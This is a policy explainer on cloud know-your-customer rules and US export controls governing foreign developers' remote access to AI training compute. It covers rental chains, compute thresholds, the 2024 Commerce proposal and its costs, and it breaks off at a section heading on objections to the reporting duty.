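# Cloud know-your-customer rules and foreign developers' remote access to training compute

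## Renting compute and checking who rents it

Cloud know-your-customer (KYC) rules legally require companies that rent out computers to establish who is renting them. The practice comes from banking, where KYC rules oblige a bank to confirm a client's identity before or while doing business with them. It has spread to cloud computing because AI developers need a great deal of compute, the computing capacity used to train or run AI models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that most AI developers cannot practically build and run their own data centres. They therefore rent compute, many of them from another country.

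The United States has written most of these rules, since US companies design the leading AI chips and run the largest clouds. Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, proposed a rule to implement the order. In November 2026 BIS issued a stricter rule that requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to certain foreign companies. Until then, export controls had not covered most such renting because BIS had held since 2009 that it was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

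### The rental chain

A developer that wants to train a model on rented machines signs a contract for a set number and type of chips for a set period. The usual arrangement is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies processors, storage and networks and the customer chooses the software that runs on them. Once the provider opens an account, the customer's engineers log in from wherever they are, so no chips cross a border. They copy their training data to the cluster and start the run. When it ends, they download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the provider rents the machines to the next customer.

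Providers rent single machines on demand, by the second or the hour, and rent larger blocks by reservation, for days or months, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how compute providers could help enforce AI regulation. Large training runs use reserved blocks because they need thousands of chips in one place with very fast links between them.

A cloud account may involve several companies. A chip owner buys the hardware. A data-centre operator supplies the building, power and cooling. A cloud provider runs the machines and sells access to them, and a reseller may buy that access in bulk and sell it on. The customer buys from the provider or the reseller. The largest American cloud companies fill every role except the customer's, and often that one too. Elsewhere, different companies tend to fill different roles. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly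 Buying Their Own Chips* describes a fast-growing group of start-ups that lease capacity from cloud firms and resell it without having bought any chips.

A Wall Street Journal investigation reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, rented 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta. US rules barred Nvidia from selling the same chips to China. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, which sold them in 32 server racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia...* Lawyers considered the rental entirely legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

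That chain involved few companies on the Indonesian side, but it could easily have involved more. When Indosat announced its partnership with Nvidia in 2024, Indosat and its subsidiary Lintasarta were to sell the cloud service, and BDx Indonesia, their joint venture with BDx Data Centers, was to operate the buildings (The Jakarta Post, *Pioneer in Indonesia Indosat collaborates with NVIDIA for sovereign AI infrastructure*, 2024). If a reseller in Singapore stood between Lintasarta and a customer in Shanghai, five parties in three countries would be involved in one training run.

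The length of the chain matters for identity checks because each company knows its own counterparty well and the others poorly. Nvidia knows Aivres, for example. A data-centre operator knows its tenant but may have no contract with the developer training a model there. Only the company that sells the final account deals with the developer directly, and it may be a foreign reseller, a non-US firm that resells a US provider's services. Whoever writes a KYC rule therefore has to decide which company must check the developer's identity and how that company will learn about the rest of the chain.

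Tencent, one of China's biggest technology companies, is reportedly renting 100,000 AI chips from Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia for about $7 billion over five years (Downing, 2026, *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*). That works out at about $1.60 per chip per hour. Neither company has disclosed which chips the deal covers.

### What a provider can and cannot see

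Providers keep customer records to send bills, catch fraud and keep their machines running. *Governing Through the Cloud* sorts these records by type, based on interviews and providers' privacy policies. The table below summarizes its findings.

| Information | Does the provider hold it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
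| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Training code, training data, model settings | No, by design | No need to |

A provider knows how much compute a customer has used more reliably than it knows who the customer is, but KYC rules are mainly concerned with identity. A shell company with a real address and a working bank account will pass a simple check. Banks have dealt with this problem for decades, with disputed results. For riskier clients, they carry out enhanced due diligence, which can include paying for an intelligence report on the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the client. *Governing Through the Cloud*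 recommends similar methods for customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model, on the grounds that there are few such customers. The recommendation is harder to apply to a reseller with hundreds of mid-sized accounts.

The provider normally cannot read the customer's data or inspect the model, but it can make inferences from chip use and network traffic. A large training run keeps many chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic among them and little traffic to the internet. Researchers have built classifiers that use such signals, and one set reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. The test conditions were favorable, however, because the researchers had mostly generated the workloads themselves on a small range of hardware. An error rate of 5% could still be too high where each mistake means reporting an innocent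 customer to a government. A customer trying to avoid detection can also split its work among several accounts or providers so that no single bill looks large.

Egan and Heim see an advantage for governments when developers rent compute instead of buying chips. A government cannot recall an exported chip or control how its owner uses it, and small chip purchases can add up to a large cluster. A cloud provider can cut off rented access at any time, and it tracks how much compute each customer has used. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, US cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before granting access to advanced AI compute.

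### Measuring a training run

Several of the rules apply only above a certain size, and working out whom they cover requires two formulas. Both count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication or an addition.

Training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training time in seconds = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation)

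Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is a rule of thumb. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, which stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

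A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A model with one trillion parameters would reach that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Completing such a run in 90 days would require roughly 32,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used training chip released in 2022, at 40% utilisation. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so at that utilisation each chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (7.78 million seconds).

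*Governing Through the Cloud* puts the requirement higher, at around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. The formula gives about 38,000 chips at that utilisation, so the difference in utilisation explains only a little of the gap. The larger estimate implies a peak speed of about 630 trillion operations per second per chip, less than two-thirds of Nvidia's rating for the version used in most large clusters. The lower estimate fits the published specification better, but a customer renting either number of chips would be conspicuous.

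Smaller models need far less compute. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2,050 H100s for the same 90 days. One with 8 billion parameters and one trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 16 H100s over the same period. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not cover either model, and developers new to the field mostly work at these smaller sizes.

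Egan and Heim note that chip-hours convert into operations, so a provider can use its own invoices to estimate how much computing a customer has done. The 10^26 run would take about 70 million H100-hours. Even at an impossible 100% utilisation it would take 28 million, so a provider that has billed a customer for fewer hours can rule out a run of this size in 16-bit arithmetic on its own machines, though the customer could have done the rest elsewhere. At the Tencent deal's rate of $1.60 an hour, the run would cost about $110 million. Downing puts that rate 43% below the standard price of an H100, so a customer without Tencent's bargaining power would pay nearer $200 million.

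Export controls use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Including the bit length keeps the H100's TPP the same in 8-bit arithmetic, where the chip runs twice as fast. TPP adds up across chips, so 1,000 H100s have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million.

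FLOP thresholds and TPP thresholds catch different customers, because FLOP measure the total work in a run, however long it takes, while TPP measures how much hardware is available at once. Those 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, so a rule with that threshold would in practice never cover their user. A rule with a threshold of ten million TPP would cover the same user from the first day.

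### Identify, report, license

The main ways governments can control who rents compute are to make providers identify their customers, make them report certain training runs, or require a licence before a transaction goes ahead. The 2024 proposal relies on identification and reporting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It would also let the Secretary of Commerce block accounts. The November 2026 rule relies on licences.

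These tools impose three burdens on developers, which differ greatly in severity. Developers may have to prove their identity or purpose (screening), they may have to wait for approval (delay), or they may be refused service (denial).

Identification requirements lead to screening. The developer submits company documents and names its owners, which takes some staff time and perhaps some loss of privacy, and then gets access to the chips. Reporting is also a form of screening, aimed at the purpose of the work. It causes no delay if the provider may file the report during the run, but it does if the run must wait until an official has read the report. A licence requirement delays every applicant and denies access to those the government turns down. Delay can be expensive because reserved chips cost money while idle. A provider may also prefer to give them to a customer who can start at once.

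In practice, KYC and export licensing overlap. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on sales of certain AI chips to China makes KYC a condition of the licence. The buyer must screen remote users so that no prohibited party gains access to the chips. The developer often does not apply for the licence itself. Under the November 2026 rule, the licence covers the movement of the chips, so the company that ships or transfers them applies, and a developer may lose access because of a decision it had no part in.

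Private companies can also refuse service on their own initiative. In November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed, a Southeast Asian cloud company, and its affiliate Speedmatrix on the Entity List, which bars listed companies from acquiring AI chips and other sensitive technology without a US licence. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor, Malaysia. *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (Malaysiakini, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reported that within days the Singapore operator DayOne, which leased 18 megawatts of data-centre capacity to Speedmatrix, was telling its lenders it would cut ties. The Entity List restricts what a company can acquire, and DayOne was Speedmatrix's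 landlord, but it was also hoping to sell shares in the United States. Any customers whose work ran on Speedmatrix's machines in DayOne's space stood to lose their service, whatever their nationality.

### Latecomers, developing countries and China

The debate over these rules often treats partly overlapping groups of countries as one. Here, a latecomer developer is a firm or public laboratory that trains its own models in a country with no frontier AI company. A developing country is one that the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income. A laboratory in Switzerland or the United Arab Emirates can be a latecomer without being in a developing country, and most developing countries have few developers that train large models.

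Country Group D:5 is the US legal category for countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes. Iran and North Korea are also on the list, as are some of the world's poorest states, including Somalia and South Sudan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the licence requirement for advanced chips depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, even if the company operates elsewhere. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese, unlike a Malaysian-owned firm in the same country. Sellers need KYC checks to apply this export control because they must know who owns each customer.

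Burdens on Chinese developers should be counted separately from those on developers in other developing countries, because China is the main target of the US controls and has frontier AI companies, which puts its developers outside the definition of a latecomer. The World Bank has long classed China as a middle-income country, so a simple tally of burdens on developing countries would include it and would consist largely of Chinese cases. Tencent's 100,000 rented chips, if they are at least as fast as H100s, are about three times the number needed for the 10^26 run above. Refusing such a customer is a deliberate aim of US policy, whereas a university in Nairobi or a start-up in Hanoi that loses access does so as a side effect.

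## The 2024 US proposal: identifying foreign cloud customers

The oldest of these US measures, Executive Order 13984, began as a response to hacking and does not mention AI. President Donald Trump signed it on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Order Allows Government to Block Use of U.S. Cloud Services* (2021), many saw it as a reaction to the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers infected a company's software and targeted government agencies, among others. Trump argued in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant...* (2021) that foreign hackers rented American servers, attacked from them and moved on before US officials could trace them through legal process. O'Brien (2021), then national security adviser, called this a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

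Commerce had 180 days to propose regulations but took three years. It published an advance notice in September 2021 and received 21 comments. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added AI to the task by calling for rules that would require US providers to report certain large training runs and make their foreign resellers verify customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant...* (2024), published on 29 January, proposes a single rule to implement both orders.

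### Who has to check whom

The duty to identify foreign customers applies to US providers of infrastructure as a service. A "US person" is a citizen, a permanent resident, a company organised under US law (including its foreign branches) or anyone located in the United States. Any other person or company that contracts for an account is a foreign customer. A Kenyan student in Boston therefore counts as a US person, but would become a foreign customer after moving back to Nairobi.

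The proposed duty does not cover foreign subsidiaries of US providers. Commenters in 2021 argued that including them would go beyond the 2021 order, and BIS agreed to leave them out. The proposal covers foreign resellers indirectly, because a US provider may supply only those that run their own identity checks.

| Seller | Must it identify foreign customers? |
|---|---|
| US company, wherever its servers are | Yes |
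| Foreign branch of a US company | Yes |
| Foreign subsidiary of a US company, selling from its own data centre | No |
| Foreign company reselling a US provider's service | Yes, as a condition of supply |
| Foreign company renting out chips it owns in its own country | No |

These definitions would not have covered INF Tech's rental in Jakarta, since an Indonesian company owned the chips and ran them in Indonesia. Coverage of Tencent's deal with Oracle would depend on which Oracle company signed the contract. If a foreign subsidiary signed, the duty would not apply to it as a provider, though it might still count as a reseller of its parent's service, a case the proposal does not address. The rule would therefore have applied to ordinary foreign customers of American clouds in every country, but not to some of the main ways Chinese companies rent advanced chips.

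The identification requirement has no compute threshold. The definition of an IaaS product covers any service that provides processing, storage or networks and lets the customer run software it chooses, including free trials and rentals of part of a single machine. A student who rents one small server for an afternoon must supply the same basic information as a laboratory that reserves thousands of H100s, although the provider may check the laboratory more thoroughly.

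BIS chose a definition it called "expansive" to reach the many kinds of service that hackers use. That makes sense for hacking, which needs little compute, but it is a poor way to find developers of large models, who make up a tiny share of cloud customers. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the i2Coalition, which represents mostly small and medium-sized hosting and network companies, warned that the wording could cover blogging platforms and file storage. It also pointed out that BIS's commentary lists services, such as content delivery networks, whose customers cannot install software.

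### What the provider collects and verifies

Each provider must write and follow a customer identification program, a document that sets out how it collects, verifies and stores identities. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it must obtain:

- the customer's name, including every name under which a business trades
- a street address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
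- for a company, the country of incorporation and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and a telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each visit

The last item amounts to an ongoing record of the customer's logins. The 2021 order had also called for national identification numbers, but BIS dropped them because it considered them unduly burdensome and unnecessary for verifying identity.

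A beneficial owner is an individual who owns or controls at least 25% of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. BIS asked for comments on how to define substantial control. Beneficial owners go through the same identification as the account holder, and a US company's account falls under the rule if even one beneficial owner is foreign.

The provider must then verify the information it has collected, using documents, other methods such as database checks, or both, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. BIS let each provider choose a method suited to its size, products and risks, which it thought would keep the burden low. i2Coalition warned that a cautious provider would demand full documents from every customer, because the proposal has no safe harbour, meaning a set of steps that would guarantee compliance.

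Providers decide how to handle failed verification, but their programs must describe when they will refuse or close an account and what redress a legitimate customer has. The draft is unclear about timing. One clause calls for verification before the account opens, but another lets a customer use the account during the checks, under restrictions or closer monitoring. BIS asked for comments on whether to permit this early access. Without it, a developer opening an account would have to wait for verification before starting a training run.

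A provider must keep records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. Every year the provider must certify to Commerce that it has reviewed and updated its program. It must also report how many foreign accounts remain unverified, how it plans to resolve each one and when it will shut them down. Having to explain unresolved accounts to the government gives providers a reason to turn doubtful applicants away early.

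The penalties also give providers a reason to refuse customers they are unsure about. A violation can bring a civil fine of $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations carry criminal fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The proposal contains no penalty for wrongly refusing a legitimate customer.

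### Resellers

A foreign reseller needs a written program that meets the same standards for identification, verification and records. Its US supplier must notify Commerce before serving a new reseller and file a certification for each reseller every year. If Commerce asks for a reseller's program, the supplier has ten days to produce it. The supplier must start closing a reseller's account if there is evidence that the reseller has no working program or makes no good-faith effort to prevent abuse. It must end the relationship within 30 days if it knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem.

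BIS would let US resellers adopt their supplier's program by agreement. It does not offer foreign resellers this option, although it expects suppliers to advise them. Foreign resellers also have more checking to do, because almost every customer of a reseller in Accra or Dhaka, for example, is foreign and needs full verification. A US provider can stop checking a customer once it has established that the customer is American.

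i2Coalition objected that customer lists are among a reseller's most valuable assets, and that handing them to a supplier, which may also be a competitor, would do serious commercial harm. As drafted, the proposal asks for less than that in ordinary cases. The supplier receives the reseller's written procedures, customer numbers and details of unverified accounts, and the identity records of verified customers can stay with the reseller. Reports on large training runs are an exception, since they name the customer.

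### The exemption for abuse prevention

A provider can avoid the identification program if Commerce accepts its Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, a plan for spotting and responding to warning signs of hacking, such as unusual account activity. Senior management or the board must approve the plan, and the provider must train staff and oversee its resellers. Commerce also considers whether the provider cooperates with law enforcement and takes part in an industry consortium that shares threat data. The Secretary of Commerce consults the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before deciding.

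An exemption can cover a whole provider, one type of account or a single foreign reseller, but only the US provider can apply. A well-run reseller in a developing country would have to persuade its supplier to apply on its behalf. The exemption does not remove the duty to report training runs.

Much of the industry preferred this route in principle but doubted that it would work in practice. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), whose members include major cloud providers, complained that Commerce would have no deadline for a decision and could revoke an exemption at any time, without notice or appeal. It expected many companies to choose identity checks as the safer investment. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024), a think tank, asked for minimum requirements, time for good-faith efforts and due process before revocation. i2Coalition noted that the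 listed warning signs include suspicious identity documents, so an exempt provider might still collect identity documents.

BIS had faced pressure both for and against exemptions. In 2021, some commenters opposed any exemptions, arguing that these would defeat the order's purpose. BIS said its proposal gave providers a path to an exemption where one was warranted, and asked for suggestions on suitable security practices.

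### The cost estimates

BIS estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 US firms and cost them between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total. For the low estimate, BIS counted only a core group of cloud providers and assumed they had no US resellers. For the high estimate, it added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the census data, while acknowledging that most probably do not resell cloud services. The average cost per affected firm is roughly $11,000 a year in the low estimate and $93,000 in the high one.

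Checking new accounts and updating the programs make up 84% of the cost at the top of the range. BIS assumed that each check would take an operations manager 20 minutes and cost $39, and that a firm would open 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that need one. Even 1,000 is very low for the largest clouds, which have far more customers. BIS also left existing customers out of the calculation, although it intended the data collection to cover them.

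i2Coalition compared the $39 with a 2022 survey by the compliance-software company Fenergo, in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on a single KYC review. It also thought that a different census category, with more than 17,000 firms, fitted the definition of IaaS better. The bank figures are a weak guide to an ordinary cloud account, since banks work under anti-money-laundering law and their most expensive reviews concern complicated corporate clients. They are more relevant to a company with owners in several countries, where 20 minutes looks optimistic.

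BIS recognised that the cost of foreign resellers' programs "would fall upon foreign entities" but did not estimate it. It said it could not count the resellers because US providers keep their reseller lists confidential. Its US figures allow a rough calculation. Writing a program costs $9,440 once, updating and certifying it costs at least $6,601 a year, and each customer check costs $39. A reseller with 1,000 new customers a year would therefore have running costs of about $46 per customer. The figure rises to about $105 with 100 new customers and $370 with 20. Lower local wages would reduce these amounts in most developing countries, but the smallest resellers would still pay several times as much per customer as the largest.

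BIS gave no monetary value for the benefits, citing a lack of data on attacks.

### What the commenters said

Friedman reported in *Inside Cybersecurity* that Commerce received nearly 500 comments, that Amazon Web Services had raised security concerns, and that BSA, a software industry association, wanted a narrower and cheaper rule. The BIS arguments below predate these objections because they come from the proposal itself, where BIS was responding to the 2021 comments.

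Many critics doubted that identity checks would stop hackers. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, shared the government's goal but expected the measures to be ineffective, according to its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). i2Coalition and CCIA cited a September 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which found that the checks were unlikely to reduce abuse and might expand the market in stolen identities. BIS had heard similar doubts in 2021. It answered that both executive orders required it to propose a rule, and that records of foreign customers would help investigators.

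The objection applies strongly to hackers, who need a cheap server for a short time and can discard a false identity afterwards. It applies less strongly to large training runs, because a customer that negotiates for thousands of chips over several months has to maintain its false identity throughout, and the supplier has good commercial reasons to investigate the customer.

On privacy, CCIA argued that a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them. BIS said providers would not have to verify the accounts of US persons, but the draft requires "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be one, which largely supports CCIA's point. CCIA added that Commerce has no authority to regulate dealings purely between Americans. In *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), the Consumer Choice Center argued that the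 proposal also threatened online free speech.

Customers abroad face a different risk, because their own government could obtain a local reseller's records. CCIA mentioned the risk to dissidents, journalists and human rights workers. BIS proposed encryption and limits on which employees could see the records, but the limits do not apply where access is lawful, so they offer little protection against a government that can legalize its own access. CCIA also expected a conflict with the European Union's data protection law, which requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. BIS believed that the law either did not protect the data or allowed an exception.

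Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, predicted that small providers would have to set up entire compliance teams, and asked for duties that vary with a firm's size and risk. BIS had considered exempting small firms but decided against it, reasoning that hackers could use even a small provider to attack a whole network. CCIA warned that compliance costs would force providers to withdraw free services, and named security tools. The same pressure would apply to the free trials that students and new companies use, since a trial account brings in no money to pay for the identity check.

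Voci also expected customers to leave American clouds. Foreign competitors generally do not verify identities, and the Chamber was already worried about Chinese providers selling below cost in emerging markets. BIS had received a similar warning in 2021 about the proposed power to block accounts, and replied that it had tried to keep down costs to US business. Neither side estimated how many customers would leave. A 20-minute check seems unlikely to drive many away, though a wait of several weeks might.

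The Chamber preferred dropping the identification program and developing best practices against abuse instead. If the program stayed, the Chamber asked BIS to check only customers from "countries of concern", which would have exempted most developing countries. Failing that, it wanted exemptions for US security and trade partners, including members of NATO and the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia) and countries with free trade agreements. Those exemptions could have covered customers in India and Morocco, but customers in Kenya and Bangladesh would still have faced checks. BIS's own version formally treats customers in Dhaka and London the same way.

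### One applicant

Suppose a start-up in Dhaka wants to train an 8-billion-parameter model for South Asian languages on one trillion tokens. It needs about 16 H100s for 90 days, which would cost close to $100,000 at the standard price implied by Downing's figures. It buys from a Bangladeshi reseller of a US cloud because the reseller accepts local currency. Two founders each own 35% of the start-up, and an investor in Singapore owns the other 30%.

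The first obstacle arises before the start-up applies, if the reseller is new. The reseller must write an identification program, and its US supplier must notify Commerce before providing any service. Commerce does not have to approve the reseller, so the wait depends mainly on the two companies. The supplier may decide that a small reseller is not worth the paperwork and the risk of a fine, as banks have sometimes decided about small foreign clients. The start-up would then have to find another reseller or buy directly from the US supplier.

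If the reseller stays in business, it asks for the start-up's company documents and identifies both founders and the investor. This screening should be quick for most applicants, but it slows down if the company register is out of date, if a founder's documents do not match or if the investor holds the shares through a fund whose controlling owner is hard to identify. The proposal sets no deadline for the reseller's decision. Whether the start-up can begin training in the meantime depends on the reseller's program and on what BIS decides about early access.

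The reseller may also refuse the start-up, since losing one sale is less harmful than accepting the wrong customer and risking the loss of its supplier. The reseller's program must include some form of redress, but the start-up has no right to appeal to Commerce or the US provider.

The checks continue after approval. If a new investor buys 25% of the start-up halfway through the run, the start-up must tell the reseller, which has to identify the new owner. If the reseller suspends the account while it does this, and the start-up has reserved the 16 chips, the start-up would pay about $1,100 a day for them to sit idle.

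The start-up can also lose access because of its reseller's conduct. If the US provider finds that the reseller has been careless with other customers and has not corrected the problem, the provider must cut the reseller off within 30 days. A 90-day training run with more than 30 days left would not finish in time. The start-up could save its partly trained weights and continue with another provider, but it would have to repeat the identity checks because the proposal has no provision for transferring its verification.

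## The 2024 US proposal: reporting training runs and blocking accounts

The 2024 proposal would also make US cloud providers report large training runs by foreign customers, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or forbid foreign accounts. The reporting duty comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, and the power over accounts, which the proposal calls "special measures", comes from President Trump's Executive Order 13984. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Commerce appears never to have finalised the proposal, so neither provision has taken effect.

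Both presidents relied on the national emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden told Congress that the new duties for cloud providers addressed that emergency and "developments in associated technologies". This legal basis explains why the reporting duty refers to hacking even though it applies to training AI models.

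### The duty to report

Under the draft regulation, a provider must file a report when it has "knowledge" of a transaction that results, or could result, in a foreign person training a "large AI model" whose potential capabilities could be used for "malicious cyber-enabled activity". A provider also has knowledge if it is aware that such training is highly probable or deliberately ignores the signs. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the full text in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024).

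The draft gives examples of less obvious cases. A US company that invests in a foreign start-up by giving it cloud credits must report if it has reason to believe the start-up will spend them on such a model. A run that starts below the technical limits must be reported if changes during training take it above them. If a provider keeps its machines in another company's building, the provider must file the report, not the landlord.

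Each report must contain:

- the customer's identity, including its ultimate beneficial owner, payment details and login addresses
- the estimated number of operations in the run
- the expected start and completion dates
- information on training practices, including the model of chip
- the policies for storing the model's weights and controlling access to them
- any security breach in the past four years that exposed model weights or source code

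BIS's commentary published with the draft mentions only the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run. A developer that read only the commentary would not expect to disclose its security history.

A provider must report a transaction within 15 days of its occurring or of learning about it. A foreign reseller has the same 15 days to report to its US supplier, which must pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. Commerce can ask for more information about anything that raises national security concerns, and the provider has another 15 days to answer.

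These deadlines do not delay the customer. The reporting clause gives Commerce no power to approve or stop a training run, so the provider can start the machines on the day the customer signs. The developer is still screened, but has to wait only if the provider requires all the answers before granting access.

A reseller's failure to report has harsher consequences. If a US provider finds that a foreign reseller has not complied and has not fixed the problem, the provider must suspend the reseller's service until it receives adequate assurances. All the reseller's customers could then lose access, including those whose work is far too small to report.

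### What counts as a large model

The draft covers any model that could help with malicious cyber activity and that has the "technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model" or other "technical parameters of concern". It sets no compute threshold. A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model that has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk. The draft's examples of malicious activity include finding software vulnerabilities, social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) and spreading disinformation.

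The Secretary of Commerce would set the technical conditions later, in interpretive rules that BIS could update as the technology changed. BIS said the conditions might include a threshold for the compute used in training.

Order 14110 set a test that applied until the Secretary acted. A model met the test if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. The cluster's machines had to be in a single data centre and connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

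The order did not specify the bit length for measuring the cluster's peak speed, which makes a large difference to the number of chips:

| Arithmetic | H100's peak speed, operations per second | H100s needed for 10^20 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 trillion | about 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 trillion | about 50,500 |

Newer chips reduce these numbers. Nvidia rates its B200, a Blackwell chip, at about 2,250 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so about 44,000 of them would be enough. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta are about a twentieth of that number.

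A cluster of 101,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation would complete 10^26 operations in 29 days. Few customers need to work that fast, and a slower run could fall outside the test because a model had to meet both conditions. A cluster of 32,000 H100s could complete the run in about 90 days, but would peak at only 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 6.3 × 10^19 in 8-bit. Even 50,000 H100s, which could finish in about two months, would reach only half the limit in 16-bit arithmetic and fall just short of it in 8-bit.

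The 100,000 chips in Tencent's reported deal with Oracle could fall above or below the limit, depending on the number format. If they match the H100, their combined peak is 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, just below the limit, and about double the limit in 8-bit. The deal also covers more than one data centre, while the test counts only machines at a single site.

### Who trains at this scale

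Few developers, if any, had reached 10^26 operations in a training run when BIS published the proposal. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes took at least 10^25 operations to train. Its highest estimates for models announced in 2024 are 3.8 × 10^25, for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. It gives no figure for a few others from that year, such as OpenAI's o1.

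xAI's Grok-3, released in early 2025, is the first model on the list with an estimate above the threshold, at 4.6 × 10^26. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 followed a few months later at 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch calls that figure speculative and thinks the true number could be as low as 5 × 10^25. When developers disclose too little, Epoch infers compute from a model's test scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

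The list stops in mid-2025, and leading developers seldom disclose their training compute, so the situation in late 2026 has to be inferred. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Spending figures support that projection. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The quarter's spending would pay for about 50 training runs of 10^26 operations at $200 million each. Much of the money goes to serving customers and running experiments, but Anthropic's newest models are almost certainly above the threshold, as are those of Google and of OpenAI, whose compute spending triples each year by Epoch's estimate.

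These companies are all American, so the duty to report foreign customers would not have covered them. A separate proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), published that September, would have made US developers report their own dual-use foundation models.

The largest foreign model with an estimate on Epoch's list is GLM-4-Plus, from the Chinese company Zhipu, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Metabrain, from the Saudi oil company Aramco, is estimated at 1.1 × 10^25, about a ninth of the threshold. On these figures, the interim test would have produced no reports on any known foreign model up to mid-2025. Chinese companies are the most likely to have reached the threshold since then, given the scale of rentals like Tencent's.

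The interim test would have posed little risk to a developer in a poorer country. Training the Dhaka start-up's 8-billion-parameter model, for example, takes about one two-thousandth of the threshold compute. The draft's vaguer wording protects the start-up less, because a cautious reseller could decide that any model able to write a convincing scam email has "parameters of concern".

### Objections to the reporting duty

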